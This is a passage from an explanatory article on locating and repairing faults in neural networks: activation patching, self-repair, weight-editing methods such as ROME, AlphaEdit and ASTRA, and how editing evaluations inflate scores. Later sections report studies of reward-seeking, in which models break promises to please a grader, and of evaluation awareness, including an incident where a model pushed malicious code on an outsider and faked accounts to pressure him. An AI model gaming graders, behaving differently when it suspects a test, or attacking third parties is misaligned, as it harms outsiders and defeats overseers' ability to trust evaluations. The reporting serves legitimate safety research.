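Suppose a box really holds two bottles and only the price per bottle is wrong. Then h = 2 is correct for one box. Patching in h = 1 still brings the price to 3, but only because it combines a wrong number of bottles with a wrong price per bottle. The patching result would be the same if the fault were in w, in u₁ or in a missing discount. It shows that the price depends on h, but not that h is wrong.

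Hase and colleagues found that the place where tracing locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it. They point out that many studies try to confirm a location by intervening there. The finding suggests that a successful intervention may add no evidence about the location.

A site can also matter to an answer without carrying any information about the question. In another of Yavuz's experiments, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's lead for the right option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

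These neurons would pass a size-matched random control, but they seem to carry no information about any particular capital. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from a question about another country, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, typically varying by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5, and the model needed this constant signal to answer any of the questions. That makes the neurons an unpromising place to correct one wrong capital, since changing their output would probably affect the other answers too. Replacing activations with those from another input is therefore a useful check alongside the random control.

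### Parts that compensate for a change

Changing one part of a transformer can also change what later parts do. The clearest evidence comes from ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the output of one attention layer at a time from a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights. They measured the effect on the logit of the model's top answer. (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.)

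When layers in the middle of the model were ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this compensation, called self-repair, came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit but now lowered it less. An earlier explanation was that models learn self-repair from dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

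*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of how suppressing an answer can look like repair. One part of a model adds x to a logit, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. If someone removes the first part, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, not by x.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied so much from token to token that they doubted a single mechanism could explain it. Sometimes the other parts overcompensated, and the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the model's rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division leaves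 the other contributions larger. Self-repair may be partly a side effect of the experiment, because an ablation can put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

The name "self-repair" suggests that a model reacts to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts behave the same way before and after it. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution of later directions to the verdict. They describe the contribution of direction r by a straight line:

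$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the direction contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is absent. Someone who compared only those two cases might conclude that the direction had changed how it works to compensate for the missing signal, although it followed the same rule in both. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight.

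Of the 81 directions the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). This is good evidence that counterweights exist but weak evidence of how common they are, because the experiment covered only one task and the researchers had chosen directions linked to words for truth and falsehood.

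Other recent work looks for heads that take over when the usual ones are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores each head by how much its importance grows after a main group of heads is removed. In 11 of 12 held-out tests, this score correlated positively with how much repair each head provided. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As the removals continued, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copied tokens gradually stopped suppressing them.

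Compensation can make a repair too weak even at the right site. Suppose a head adds 10 to the logit of a wrong answer, later parts subtract 7 in response, and the wrong answer leads the right one by 5. Removing the head would also end the subtraction, so the logit would fall by only 3 and the model would still give the wrong answer. An engineer who looked only at the head's contribution would have expected a drop of 10, enough to correct the answer. Most of these experiments removed parts that supported the model's normal prediction, so they don't show how strongly a model would offset a deliberate repair.

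### Supplying the right behaviour

Knowing exactly where a model goes wrong doesn't determine what it should do instead. Meng and colleagues could use ROME to write either a true or a false answer into the same layer. The intended answer therefore has to come from outside the model, which is especially clear when the model correctly learned a fact that has since changed.

Models that write code have this problem whenever a software library is updated. For example, a newer version of Python removed the argument `loop` from the function `wait_for`, but a model trained on older code may keep including it. Inspecting the model's weights would not reveal that the library had changed.

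*Mind the Gaps* (October 2026) presents ASTRA, a method for repairing such errors directly in the weights. For each error, ASTRA receives a description of the new interface and a program that uses it correctly. It runs the model over this program and compares the logit of each correct token with that of its strongest competitor. In the `wait_for` example, the correct token is a closing parenthesis, but the model gives a higher logit to a comma, which would introduce another argument. ASTRA treats a token as failing unless its logit is at least 5 higher than the competitor's.

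It then decides which neurons to change by giving each neuron j the score

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \sum_t \left|\frac{k_{j,t}\,(c_t \cdot w_j)}{s_t}\right|$$

where the sum covers all failing tokens t. Here k is the neuron's activation, w its outgoing weights, c the direction that favours the correct token over its competitor, and s the factor from the rescaling step. A neuron scores highly if it is active and its output strongly affects the choice between the two tokens, in either direction. ASTRA selects high-scoring neurons from the quarter of the layers with the highest total scores, which in practice are late ones.

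Finally, it calculates a change δw to each neuron's outgoing weights so that every failing token gains the extra lead g that it needs:

$$\sum_j \frac{k_{j,t}\,(c_t \cdot \delta w_j)}{s_t} = g_t$$

ASTRA computes this repair in closed form, by solving equations instead of training the model step by step. The equations have many solutions even after ASTRA has chosen the neurons and the target. Suppose one token needs an extra lead of 5 and the two available neurons have activations of 1 and 2. If a and b are the amounts by which their outputs shift towards the correct token, and s is 1, the only requirement is a + 2b = 5. The pairs (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all meet it. ASTRA picks the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, which here is (1, 2). It also penalizes changes more heavily for neurons that are often active on other prompts.

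The equations don't account for how the change affects later layers, so ASTRA reruns the repaired model and solves new equations for any tokens that still fail, for up to ten rounds.

The experiments used three models and 1,330 programming tasks in Python and Rust. On average, the models passed 20.1% of the tasks before repair and 66.7% after it. With STAR, the best of the other methods, they passed 48.4%. Each repair took 2.7 seconds. However, the test was the same task in different words, without the description of the new interface. A model could pass by learning that particular program, so the 66.7% doesn't show how often it would use the new interface correctly in other programs.

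When the experimenters solved the equations with every neuron in the selected layers free to change, the neurons that contributed most to the solution were mostly not the ones with the highest scores. The two sets shared 15% to 20% of their combined members, compared with about 2% for unrelated sets of that size. A high score partly reflects what a neuron's output already does, but a repair can give an active neuron a new output.

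The choice of neurons still mattered in some models. With the same equations and the same number of neurons, choosing neurons by ASTRA's scores led to overall success rates 8.1 and 11.0 percentage points higher than choosing them by two gradient-based scores. The advantage was over 20 points in OpenCoder-8B, but there was no significant difference in OxCoder-9B. The method of calculating the change mattered more. Correcting the failing tokens one after another, instead of together, lowered the success rate by 34.2 points.

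*Mind the Gaps* doesn't test repairs at random neurons, so we can't tell how much of ASTRA's success depends on its scores. The 2% figure is the overlap expected by chance and doesn't measure how well repairs at random neurons would work. The missing test would be easy to add by solving the same equations for random neurons in the same layers.

### When naming the fault is enough

One objection is that these are problems of incomplete diagnosis, and that repair is easy once someone knows what went wrong as well as where. In software, agents gained more on most sets of tasks when they received a description of the bug's cause along with its location. Stronger support comes from *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* by Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), who planted faults in four vision models and had Claude Opus 5.5 try to repair them.

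The faults imitated mistakes people can make when moving a model to a new system, such as swapping colour channels or storing weights in the wrong order. In most rounds, the agent didn't know whether the model had a fault. It could read the weights freely and run the model up to 50 times, but could not train it or see a fault-free copy. At the end, it submitted a diagnosis and an edit to the weights. Li and colleagues counted a model as repaired if the edit restored at least 80% of the lost performance.

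| Diagnosis | Faulty models | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mechanism and place | 124 | 115 (93%) |
| Partly right | 25 | 8 (32%) |
| Wrong | 13 | 0 |

The agent also left all 21 sound models unedited. These results show that a full diagnosis can be nearly enough for a repair, but the type of fault made this much more likely. One of the faults flipped kernels, the small grids of weights that a vision model slides across an image. Flipping them again restores the original exactly. If φ is the flip, θ the original weights and θ′ the faulty ones, then φ(θ′) = θ, and the required edit is

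$$\Delta = \varphi(\theta') - \theta'$$

Naming this fault and its location therefore determines the repair. If we learned that someone had accidentally doubled w in the bottle network, halving it would be right by definition, and we wouldn't need to know what an order should cost. Li and colleagues chose faults with a known exact or nearly exact inverse and used the model without the fault as the standard.

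Repairs were less reliable when the agent couldn't work out how to reverse the fault. One fault shuffled a layer's input channels, typically 256 of them. In one set of three segmentation models, which label each pixel of an image, the agent found the shuffled layer every time but recovered the right order only once. In the other two models, it switched off the damaged branch, which restored less than 30% of the lost performance. Another fault reset stored averages in an object detector. The agent diagnosed it in all three models, but restored only 59% to 72% of the performance because the original averages came from training data it didn't have.

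The agent also did better when it could tell what normal activations looked like. ResNet-50 stores the average and spread of its activations from training, so the agent could look for the first layer whose activations departed from those values. The Vision Transformer stores no such record, and neither do ordinary transformer language models. When Li and colleagues supplied one for the Vision Transformer, the agent repaired 8 of 12 models instead of 4, and the number of faulty models it declared sound fell from 4 to 0.

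A correct diagnosis may also have contributed less than the table suggests. The agent could try an edit on labelled images before writing its diagnosis, so it could have learned from a successful repair that the diagnosis was right. Simple faults are also probably easier both to diagnose and to repair. And a "partly right" diagnosis could mean either that the agent found where the fault was but not how it worked, or that it found only one of two faults, so the 32% is not a success rate for knowing the location alone.

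Once the possible faults are known, trying each of them may work as well as reasoning about the cause. After the main experiments, Li and colleagues wrote a script that tested a list of known faults. It repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, compared with the agent's 33. On five new types of fault, the script repaired 4 of 15 models and the agent repaired all 15. The new faults also had exact inverses, and Li and colleagues note that their study doesn't show the agent could handle less orderly damage.

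Few faults in language models can be repaired by undoing a change. If fine-tuning has made a model malicious, its developer can at least go back to the earlier version. But if a model has invented facts or agreed too readily with users since its original training, there is no earlier version without the fault, so someone has to decide what the model should do instead.

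## Repaired models that pass their tests and fail elsewhere

Papers on model editing usually report three scores. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates them with an edit that changes a model's answer for the president of Mexico to Claudia Sheinbaum. Reliability is how often an edited model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generality is how often it gives that answer to rewordings of the question. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

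A model can do well on reliability, generality and locality and still be badly repaired. Reliability covers only the question that the editing method optimized for, like the one failing test that guides a program repair. Generality covers only rewordings of that question, so it doesn't show whether the model can reason with the new fact. Locality depends on which unrelated questions the tester picks. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pair an edit about the husband of Grete Stern, a photographer, with a question about when a clock tower in London was built. An edit could corrupt everything else the model knows about Stern without affecting that answer.

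Edits that do nothing also score well on locality, since an unedited model changes none of its answers. *HiEdit* (2026) compared several methods over 8,000 edits made one at a time. Some methods scored high on neighbouring facts in CounterFact only because most of their edits had failed.

Researchers also define success differently. Meng and colleagues reported 96.4% success for ROME on reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL, counting an edit as successful if the new answer became more likely than the old one. A model that gives the new answer a probability of 0.02 and the old one 0.01 passes that test, but it would probably write something else. Yang and colleagues instead checked how many of the answer's tokens the model predicted, and ROME scored 45.2% on reworded CounterFact prompts in Llama-2-7b-chat. The studies used different models too, but the stricter measure probably explains much of the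 gap.

### Tests that supplied part of the answer

Yang and colleagues tried six editing methods on three models, first with the usual tests and then under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a dataset of 19,249 questions, QAEdit, from three collections of general-knowledge questions, and edited only answers that the model had got wrong. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. Average reliability on QAEdit was 95.6% in the usual tests and 38.9% in the realistic ones. (The paper's headline figure, 38.5%, is for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.)

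Harder questions can't explain most of the fall, because scores on the older datasets fell as well, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The usual tests had been helping the models. They relied on teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training, in which the model sees the correct earlier tokens of the answer, y\*, when it predicts the next one. In ordinary use, a model sees only the tokens it has written itself, ŷ. For a question x, the two procedures are

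$$\hat y_j = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x, y^*_{<j}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat y_j = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x, \hat y_{<j})$$

Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gets the first one wrong. With teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct first token, and the model may then predict the other three correctly and score 75%. Without teacher forcing, the model continues from its own mistake and may give an entirely different answer.

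The usual tests raised scores in other ways too. They repeated the exact question used in the edit with nothing before it, cut off the output at the length of the right answer, and gave credit for partial matches. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions and changed the test step by step. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it. The figures are reliability in percent.

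| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut-off at the right length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store their edits in an added memory. GRACE's edits depended so much on the exact prompt that adding a few instructions before the question more than halved its score.

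For the other four methods, removing the cut-off did the most damage. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another began with the expected answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The edits may not have caused all of this, because Llama-3-8b isn't a chat model and might run on even without them. But Llama-2-7b-chat is a chat model, and its reliability after ROME edits still fell from 95.5% in the usual QAEdit test to 58.5% in the realistic one.

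Some later work takes the stricter approach. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as one of its main tests, and notes that existing methods often do well with teacher forcing but much worse without it after large changes to the weights.

### Facts that should change and facts that shouldn't

When one fact changes, others often should too. If the Space Needle stood in Paris, it would be in France and would no longer belong on a list of Seattle's landmarks, but its architect would be the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these further changes ripple effects and introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. Well-known editing methods often failed to make these changes. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences and none that take more than two steps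 of reasoning, so it probably understates the problem.

ROME's formula suggests one reason. An edit changes what the model retrieves for keys that resemble the Space Needle's. A question about Seattle's landmarks never mentions the Space Needle, so it produces different keys, which ROME is designed to disturb as little as possible. This protects unrelated facts, but it also keeps the edit from reaching related ones. Moving the edit to another layer wouldn't solve this, because the edit request doesn't specify which other facts should change with it.

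Ripple effects were still a research problem in 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proposed optimizing an edit jointly with the facts around it. Yang and colleagues did not test for ripple effects, so even the 38.9% measures only whether the model could repeat the new answer.

Edits can also change answers they should leave alone. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested edited models on four kinds of question to which the new answer was wrong. Nearly all the successfully edited models gave the new answer a much higher probability than the original model did. The effect was very strong when the edited statement came just before an unrelated question. Two editing methods seemed to overfit less, but they also scored poorly on paraphrases, so many of their edits had probably not worked.

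Methods that locate a fact before editing it, such as ROME and MEMIT, were especially prone to link the new answer to the subject regardless of the question. Word order may be part of the reason. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model processes "Needle" without access to the words that follow. The edited layer therefore adds the information for the new answer, "Paris", whether the sentence continues with the city, the architect or the year of construction. Later layers have to suppress that information when it isn't relevant.

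*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a more basic failure. The researchers edited models with statements of the form "X is Y" or "X is not Y", then prompted them with "X is" or "X is not". In all four combinations, the models tended to answer Y. The edits seem to have linked the two names regardless of what the sentence meant. The usual scores would not detect this, because they test paraphrases of the original question, not negations.

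### Damage from many edits

Keeping a model up to date by editing would require many edits to the same model. Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 consecutive QAEdit edits. Average reliability under realistic conditions fell to 9.3%, or about 3% without FT-M, which scored 40.5%. ROME scored 0.1% on all three models.

The edits also damaged unrelated knowledge. Under realistic conditions, no model edited with ROME or MEMIT scored above 2.8% for locality, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. GRACE scored 100% for locality but at most 2.2% for reliability, which measures whether the edit itself works, so it left other answers intact mainly because it changed very little.

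When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, the first batch worked well at first but lost much of its effect as the others followed, and later batches were less effective from the start. MEMIT did better when it made all its edits at once. Even so, no combination of method and batch size that they tried on Llama-3-8b reached 30% reliability for 1,000 edits.

Small side effects can add up over many edits. As a rough calculation, suppose each edit randomly pushes an unrelated fact 1% of the way toward a wrong answer or 1% away from it. After 1,000 edits, the typical displacement is about √1000 × 1%, or 32% of the way. If every push is toward the wrong answer, the answer is wrong after 100 edits. By 2024, several groups had found that edits could also harm abilities unrelated to the edited facts, and researchers then developed methods to limit the damage.

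AlphaEdit is the best known of these, and Yang and colleagues did not test it. It starts from a sample of keys, K₀, for knowledge that the edit should preserve. Before it applies a change Δ to the matrix W, it multiplies the change by a projection P, which blocks any response to the directions those keys occupy. Since PK₀ = 0,

$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = W K_0$$

and the output for the preserved keys stays the same.

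In the earlier example with two-number keys, a ROME edit at (1, 0) also gave a subject with key (0.6, 0.8) 60% of the change. If that subject is in the sample, AlphaEdit makes the edit depend only on how far a key lies along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to the subject's key. The subject then receives none of the change, and the edit can still have its full effect at (1, 0), which lies partly along that direction. But a third subject with key (0.8, 0.6), which isn't in the sample, still receives 35% of the change, compared with 80% under ROME.

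*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) makes the same point about real models. The guarantee holds only if the directions to protect are identified exactly, but the method has to estimate them from a limited sample. Each edit therefore slightly changes the directions it should leave alone, and a successor, BetaEdit, measures how these changes accumulate.

Results differ on how long the protection lasts. AlphaEdit's developers found general ability largely unchanged after 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) continued to 10,000 edits and found a decline beginning at about 5,000, most persistently in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, but no collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) made 10,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, in rounds of 100, and reported that the model's scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, collapsed. The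 models and tests may have differed enough to explain both results.

The choice of sample can matter a great deal. *Moir* reports that with the usual statistics from Wikipedia text, AlphaEdit was stable on OLMo 2 and Llama 3, but Qwen3's scores in mathematics and programming fell to nearly zero. With statistics from *Moir*'s own method, those scores stayed close to normal. The small amount of code in Wikipedia articles may partly explain the drop, although the other two models didn't have this problem. AlphaEdit is clearly a large improvement on ROME and MEMIT for long series of edits, but it can protect only the knowledge that its sample represents.

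### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Developers usually correct broader faults, such as dishonesty, by training the model further. In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's outputs and rewards the behaviour the developers want. A model can earn that reward by becoming more honest, or by working out what the grader rewards and producing it. The second strategy, called reward-seeking, looks the same as the first whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

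To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers didn't put this in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or taken it for a test. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it could either complete the work or keep a promise to a supervisor.

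The models were two stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The later stage broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, but only 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership then wanted the task completed. A model loyal to its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. For the earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%.

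Both sets of documents lowered the earlier stage's rate well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The exact size of the change between stages is therefore uncertain. But 14 coding tests also showed a general trend towards siding with the grader as training went on, while preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers also applied their method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards whatever the documents said the grader wanted, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

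Training against a fault might teach a model only that graders penalize it in certain situations. The model would then pass tests that resemble those situations but might misbehave where it detects no grader, or a careless one. Training on a wider range of situations may not help, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores perfectly in all of them. Højmark and colleagues argue this but did not try to repair the o3 models. They cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

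### Models that recognize a test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

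*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether other models would do the same, using 100 simulated security challenges in which a model could try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, or one run in 300, and the later Opus 5.5 never did. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

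The newer Claude models showed almost none of the fault in testing, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 had raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence how much of the drop comes from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

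The difficulty is that the measured attack rate, r, mixes two kinds of run. If a model recognizes the test in a share q of runs, attacks at rate a in those runs and attacks at rate b in the rest, then

$$r = qa + (1-q)\,b$$

A model's attack rate outside tests is closer to b, its rate in runs where it doesn't recognize the test. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognizes a test, and its measured rate is 1%. Then b is 1% if it never recognizes the test, 10% if it recognizes it in 90% of runs, and 50% if it recognizes it in 98%.

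The same formula suggests that test recognition is unlikely to explain the whole change in Claude. If Mythos 5.1 attacked in 60% of the runs it took for real, it would have to recognize the test in 99.5% of runs to score 0.3% overall. If it recognized the test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the others would be 3%, far below 60% but ten times the measured figure. Counting the runs in which a model mentions its suspicion can't settle this, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

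Anthropic uses a model's activations to try to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the activations indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes behaviour, so the audit gives some idea of q in the formula but not of the difference between a and b.

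A model that recognizes a simulation can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case its 32% attack rate overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

Another experiment gives a more direct reason to doubt that good scores on the 100 challenges carry over to other situations. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the original incident at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and let several models continue from there with a simulated internet. They gave the models a summary of the work so far and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack, although they had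 almost never delivered one in the 100 challenges. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the models here were continuing an attack rather than starting one, and the researchers also counted preparations for an attack. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models compared that did not attack.

Direct questions would also have been a poor test. With all 16 statements in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, but when the researchers asked it about the attack separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

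### How far the comparison with software goes

Much of this is what software engineers call test overfitting. An edit that works only with teacher forcing, or that gives the same answer to a question and its negation, resembles a patch that passes a weak test suite. Kali's patches passed because no test covered the functions they deleted. Similarly, a damaged model can pass because its locality questions don't cover what the edit broke. Held-out questions reveal these faults in models, as held-out test suites do in programs.

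A program, however, doesn't detect that it is being tested unless someone writes code for that purpose, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests on its diesel cars. The bad patch to `mean` turns every 8 into 12 whether or not it is being tested. A held-out test is useful because the program handles it like any other input. But a model trained with graders may respond to signs that it is in a test, such as an artificial setting, and a new test can share those signs even if all its questions are new. Running more tests of the same kind would then measure r more precisely without adding any information about b.

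## From a suspected location to a validated repair

Someone who has found a suspicious site in a model still has to choose a repair and show that it works. To illustrate a sensible order of work, suppose a shop's chat assistant sometimes tells customers that they can return goods within 60 days, when the limit is 30. It usually does this after a customer has mentioned 60 days.

### Setting the target and the tests

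Before looking inside the model, the shop's engineers should write down what has to change and what has to stay the same. The assistant should give the 30-day limit whatever the customer says. It should still accept corrections about things the customer knows better, such as a name or an address, and its other answers should be as good as before. Without the last two requirements, a repair that made the assistant contradict every customer would pass.

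They should also set tests aside at this point. If they have 200 conversations in which the assistant agreed to 60 days, they can use 100 to find a site, design repairs and choose between them, and save the other 100 for one final test. All rewordings of a conversation belong in the same half, or the final test will partly repeat the design examples. The engineers also need ordinary conversations, conversations in which the customer is right, and some in an unfamiliar form, such as transcripts of phone calls.

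The order matters because the examples engineers look at influence every later choice, including the site and strength of the edit. *Mind the Gaps* chose the settings for ASTRA, its method for updating code models, on one in eight of the programming tasks, then included those tasks in its 66.7% success rate. It also reported a rate of 65.9% without those tasks, so the overlap made little difference in this case.

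### Stating a cause that could turn out to be wrong

The engineers should state a suspected cause as well as a location, because they can predict very little about the assistant's behaviour from knowing that the fault is in layer 14. If the assistant never learned the 30-day rule properly, it should also make mistakes when a customer asks a neutral question. If it learned the rule but defers to customers, it should get neutral questions right but also give in to customers about delivery charges. A few dozen new conversations could distinguish these causes, which call for different repairs.

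Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Lee and colleagues who studied unlearning) make a general argument for this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that explaining a model's behaviour by its internal workings can be a way of evaluating the model, but only if the explanation meets scientific standards. It should be falsifiable, meaning that a specific test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on other kinds of input; and predictive, meaning that they can use it to anticipate failures they haven't yet seen.

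Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose one neuron causes this choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the translation biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Both explanations fit all the training data, but they make different predictions about a woman who is a doctor, so testing a sentence about one would help to decide between them.

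Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods against the three standards, and none clearly meets them all. They rate probes as reproducible and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, partly because a feature found on one kind of text may not work on another. For example, a feature for refusing requests, found on chat-formatted text, failed to generalize to web text. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

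They also suggest that people can act on an explanation because it lets them make predictions. That seems right for diagnosis, but prediction isn't enough for repair. If the shop knows that the assistant defers to customers, it can predict which conversations will go wrong, but it still has to decide when the assistant should defer.

### Trying several sites and types of repair

What a location can decide depends on the type of repair.

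| Repair | What a location can decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight edit | Which weights to edit | Their new values |
| Fine-tuning | Which weights to leave trainable | The examples, the loss and the length of training |
| Steering | Where to add a vector | Its direction and strength, and when to add it |

The engineers should try several sites, because the one with the strongest signal may not be the best place for a change. Needing a large change is an early warning that a site may be a poor choice, though it isn't always reliable. In the *Mind the Gaps* experiments on OpenCoder-8B, neurons chosen by gradients gave much worse repairs than neurons chosen by ASTRA's scores. The gradient-chosen neurons typically needed changes of 35% to 55% of their original outgoing weights, compared with 17% to 24% for ASTRA's. In OxCoder-9B, the gradient-chosen neurons also needed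 changes more than twice as large, but success didn't fall significantly.

If the fault comes from the data, fixing the data should come first. Suppose the shop's training data includes an old web page with a 60-day limit. If developers edit the weights but leave the page in place, the next training run may bring the error back. For a rule that changes often, the simplest fix may be to include the current version in the instructions the assistant receives with every conversation.

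Ordinary fine-tuning is the better first choice when a fault affects many kinds of input and examples of the right behaviour are easy to write, as they are for deference. For instance, GPT-4o's emergent misalignment largely disappeared after training on about 120 good examples. A direct edit makes more sense for a single fact with a known answer, or for an urgent repair that someone may want to undo. *Mind the Gaps* compares such an edit to a hotfix that developers apply between retrainings and can store as a small file, review and remove.

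The better choice can also depend on the model. As a baseline, the same experimenters gave each model ten steps of LoRA training without first locating any neurons. OxCoder-9B then passed 45.2% of the Python tasks, not significantly fewer than the 47.3% it passed after ASTRA's repairs. Averaged across models, LoRA also took about half as long as ASTRA. But in the much smaller MiniCPM5-1B, LoRA raised the pass rate only from 7.4% to 7.7%, while ASTRA raised it to 40.2%. The experimenters used default settings for LoRA, so better settings might have narrowed that gap.

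### Checking whether the location helped

Suppose the engineers choose an edit to 16 attention heads, and it fixes 60 of the 100 failures they saved. (These numbers, and those in the next calculation, are invented.) They then try the same kind of edit on ten random sets of 16 heads, putting the same effort into tuning, much as Jha compared edits to suspicious lines with edits elsewhere in the program. The edits to random sets fix between 50 and 61 failures.

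If one of ten random sets of heads did better than the located heads, the location has added no measurable benefit. The located heads came second out of eleven, and heads chosen at random would come first or second about 18% of the time. Even first place would be weak evidence, since chance would produce it one time in eleven. The engineers would need 19 random sets to reduce that to one in 20. If they doubt the localization method, they can also test it on a fault they planted, whose location they already know.

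An edit that fixes 60 failures may still be worth using, but the engineers no longer have evidence that these heads are special, so they have no reason to monitor them for signs of deference. They should also compare the edit with a repair that ignores the location, such as fine-tuning the whole model on the same design conversations. If that fixes 66 failures and does no more damage, they didn't need to locate the heads to repair the model.

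### Weighing repairs against breakage

If failures make up a share f of all use, a repair fixes a share r of them, and it breaks a share b of everything else, then the change in the share of good answers is

$$\text{net benefit} = f\,r - (1-f)\,b$$

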